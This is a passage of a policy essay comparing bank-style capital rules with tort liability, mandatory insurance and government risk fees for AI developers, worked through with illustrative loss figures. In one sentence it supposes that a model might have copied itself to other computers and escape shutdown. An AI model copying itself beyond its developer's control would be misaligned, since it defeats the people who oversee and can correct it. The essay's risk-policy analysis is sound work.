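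*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) addresses harms too large for any developer to pay for. Weil, a legal scholar, wants courts to add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer took such a risk. To illustrate, suppose that releasing a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance of $2 trillion of harm (an expected loss of $200 million) and a one-in-ten chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. Adding $2 billion to the damages for the smaller accident would make the developer pay that $200 million on average. Developers would then pay for near misses, which the bank rules ignored, but courts would still need to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance.

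*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) uses nuclear power as a precedent for AI. US law requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and to share the cost of a large accident at any operator's plant, up to an industry total of roughly $16 billion. Trout recommends mandatory insurance for AI developers too, partly because insurers would have a reason to model the risk, monitor developers and press for safer practices. A $16 billion fund for AI would cover about 80% of the $20 billion cyber loss in the example, and less than 1% of either catastrophe.

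*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure risks that no private insurer would accept and charge developers a fee based on risk. The government would estimate the risks by surveying experts, including the developers, and would score their answers in a way meant to reward honesty. If the fee equalled expected loss, the developer in the example would pay $5.2 billion a year, or $4.0 billion after improving its biological safeguards.

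There are good reasons to doubt insurers as regulators. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) argue that insurers often have neither the incentive nor the information to make their customers safer. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding a risk or capping what it pays. With a cap of $1 billion, it would have little reason to care whether a catastrophe costs $20 billion or $2 trillion.

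Regulators could also set a capital requirement for developers. For illustration, applying the 2017 formula's coefficients to a developer with $50 billion of revenue would require $8.07 billion of capital. That is about 40% of the cyber loss in the example and 0.4% of the loss from a catastrophe. The rule would at least ensure that shareholders had something to lose and that victims of a moderate accident had a solvent company to sue. However, the richest developers would find it easiest to meet, although their models might be the most dangerous.

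### Where the comparison with banks fails

Bank capital absorbs a bank's own losses, but an AI developer whose model helps cause a pandemic might not lose anything directly. Its capital would go toward the victims' losses only if they could prove the developer was responsible and a court made it pay.

The harm can also far exceed what the developer is able to pay. Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that the developer in the example has $100 billion available to pay claims and that courts hold it fully liable. It would pay all of the $20 billion cyber loss but only 5% of the $2 trillion biological catastrophe. Cutting the annual chance of the biological catastrophe from 0.08% to 0.02% would save society an average of $1.2 billion a year but save the developer only $60 million. If the safeguards cost $500 million a year, they would be well worth it for society but not for the developer.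 Doubling the developer's capital to $200 billion would raise its saving to $120 million, still far less than the safeguards cost.

Banks have a milder version of this problem. Their shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and taxpayers may cover the rest, but supervisors can close a failing bank, sell its business and protect its depositors. Closing an AI developer would not stop a virus that was already spreading, and might not shut down a model that had copied itself to other computers.

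Even a developer with $2 trillion of capital could also only compensate the survivors of a catastrophe. A regulator therefore has to prevent such events, and requiring capital does that only indirectly, by making the developer more careful. The comparison with banks works better for cyber losses that a large company could pay, where the harm is mostly financial and insurers already have some data.

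### Ranking models and setting prices

Supporters of a total could reply that it does not have to be accurate to be useful. Someone choosing between two models only needs to know which is more dangerous, and an insurer can quote a price with a wide margin for error. Even without a total, a regulator with a limited staff still has to compare developers to decide which to inspect first.

Ranking requires less information than measuring. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another but not by how much. If one model is riskier than another on cyber, biology and autonomy, it is riskier overall under any sensible weights. A total helps only when each model is riskier in some areas, and then the ranking can depend on how the total is calculated.

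| Model (illustrative) | Cyber chance | Biological chance | Autonomy chance | Expected loss | Combined 99.9% figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.02% | 0.08% | $4.0 billion | $20 billion |
| B | 1% | 0.08% | 0.08% | $3.4 billion | $2 trillion |

Model A has the higher expected loss, but model B has the higher value-at-risk. If a biological attack did more than $3 trillion of harm instead of $2 trillion, B would have the higher expected loss too. Harm on that scale is plausible, since Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion. A rough total could still identify a model whose expected loss is 50 times another's, but the two models in the table are too close to rank this way.

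The argument is stronger for prices. Expected loss changes gradually with probability, so a small error in the probability causes only a small error in the fee. A large error could still make the fee far too low. If the true biological chance were 0.8% instead of 0.08%, the right fee for the original model would be $19.6 billion, not $5.2 billion. But even at the lower fee, improving its biological safeguards would save the developer $1.2 billion a year in fees, compared with $60 million in liability. A fee that is too low could therefore still improve safety, as long as the government didn't treat payment as permission to release a model that had failed a separate safety limit.
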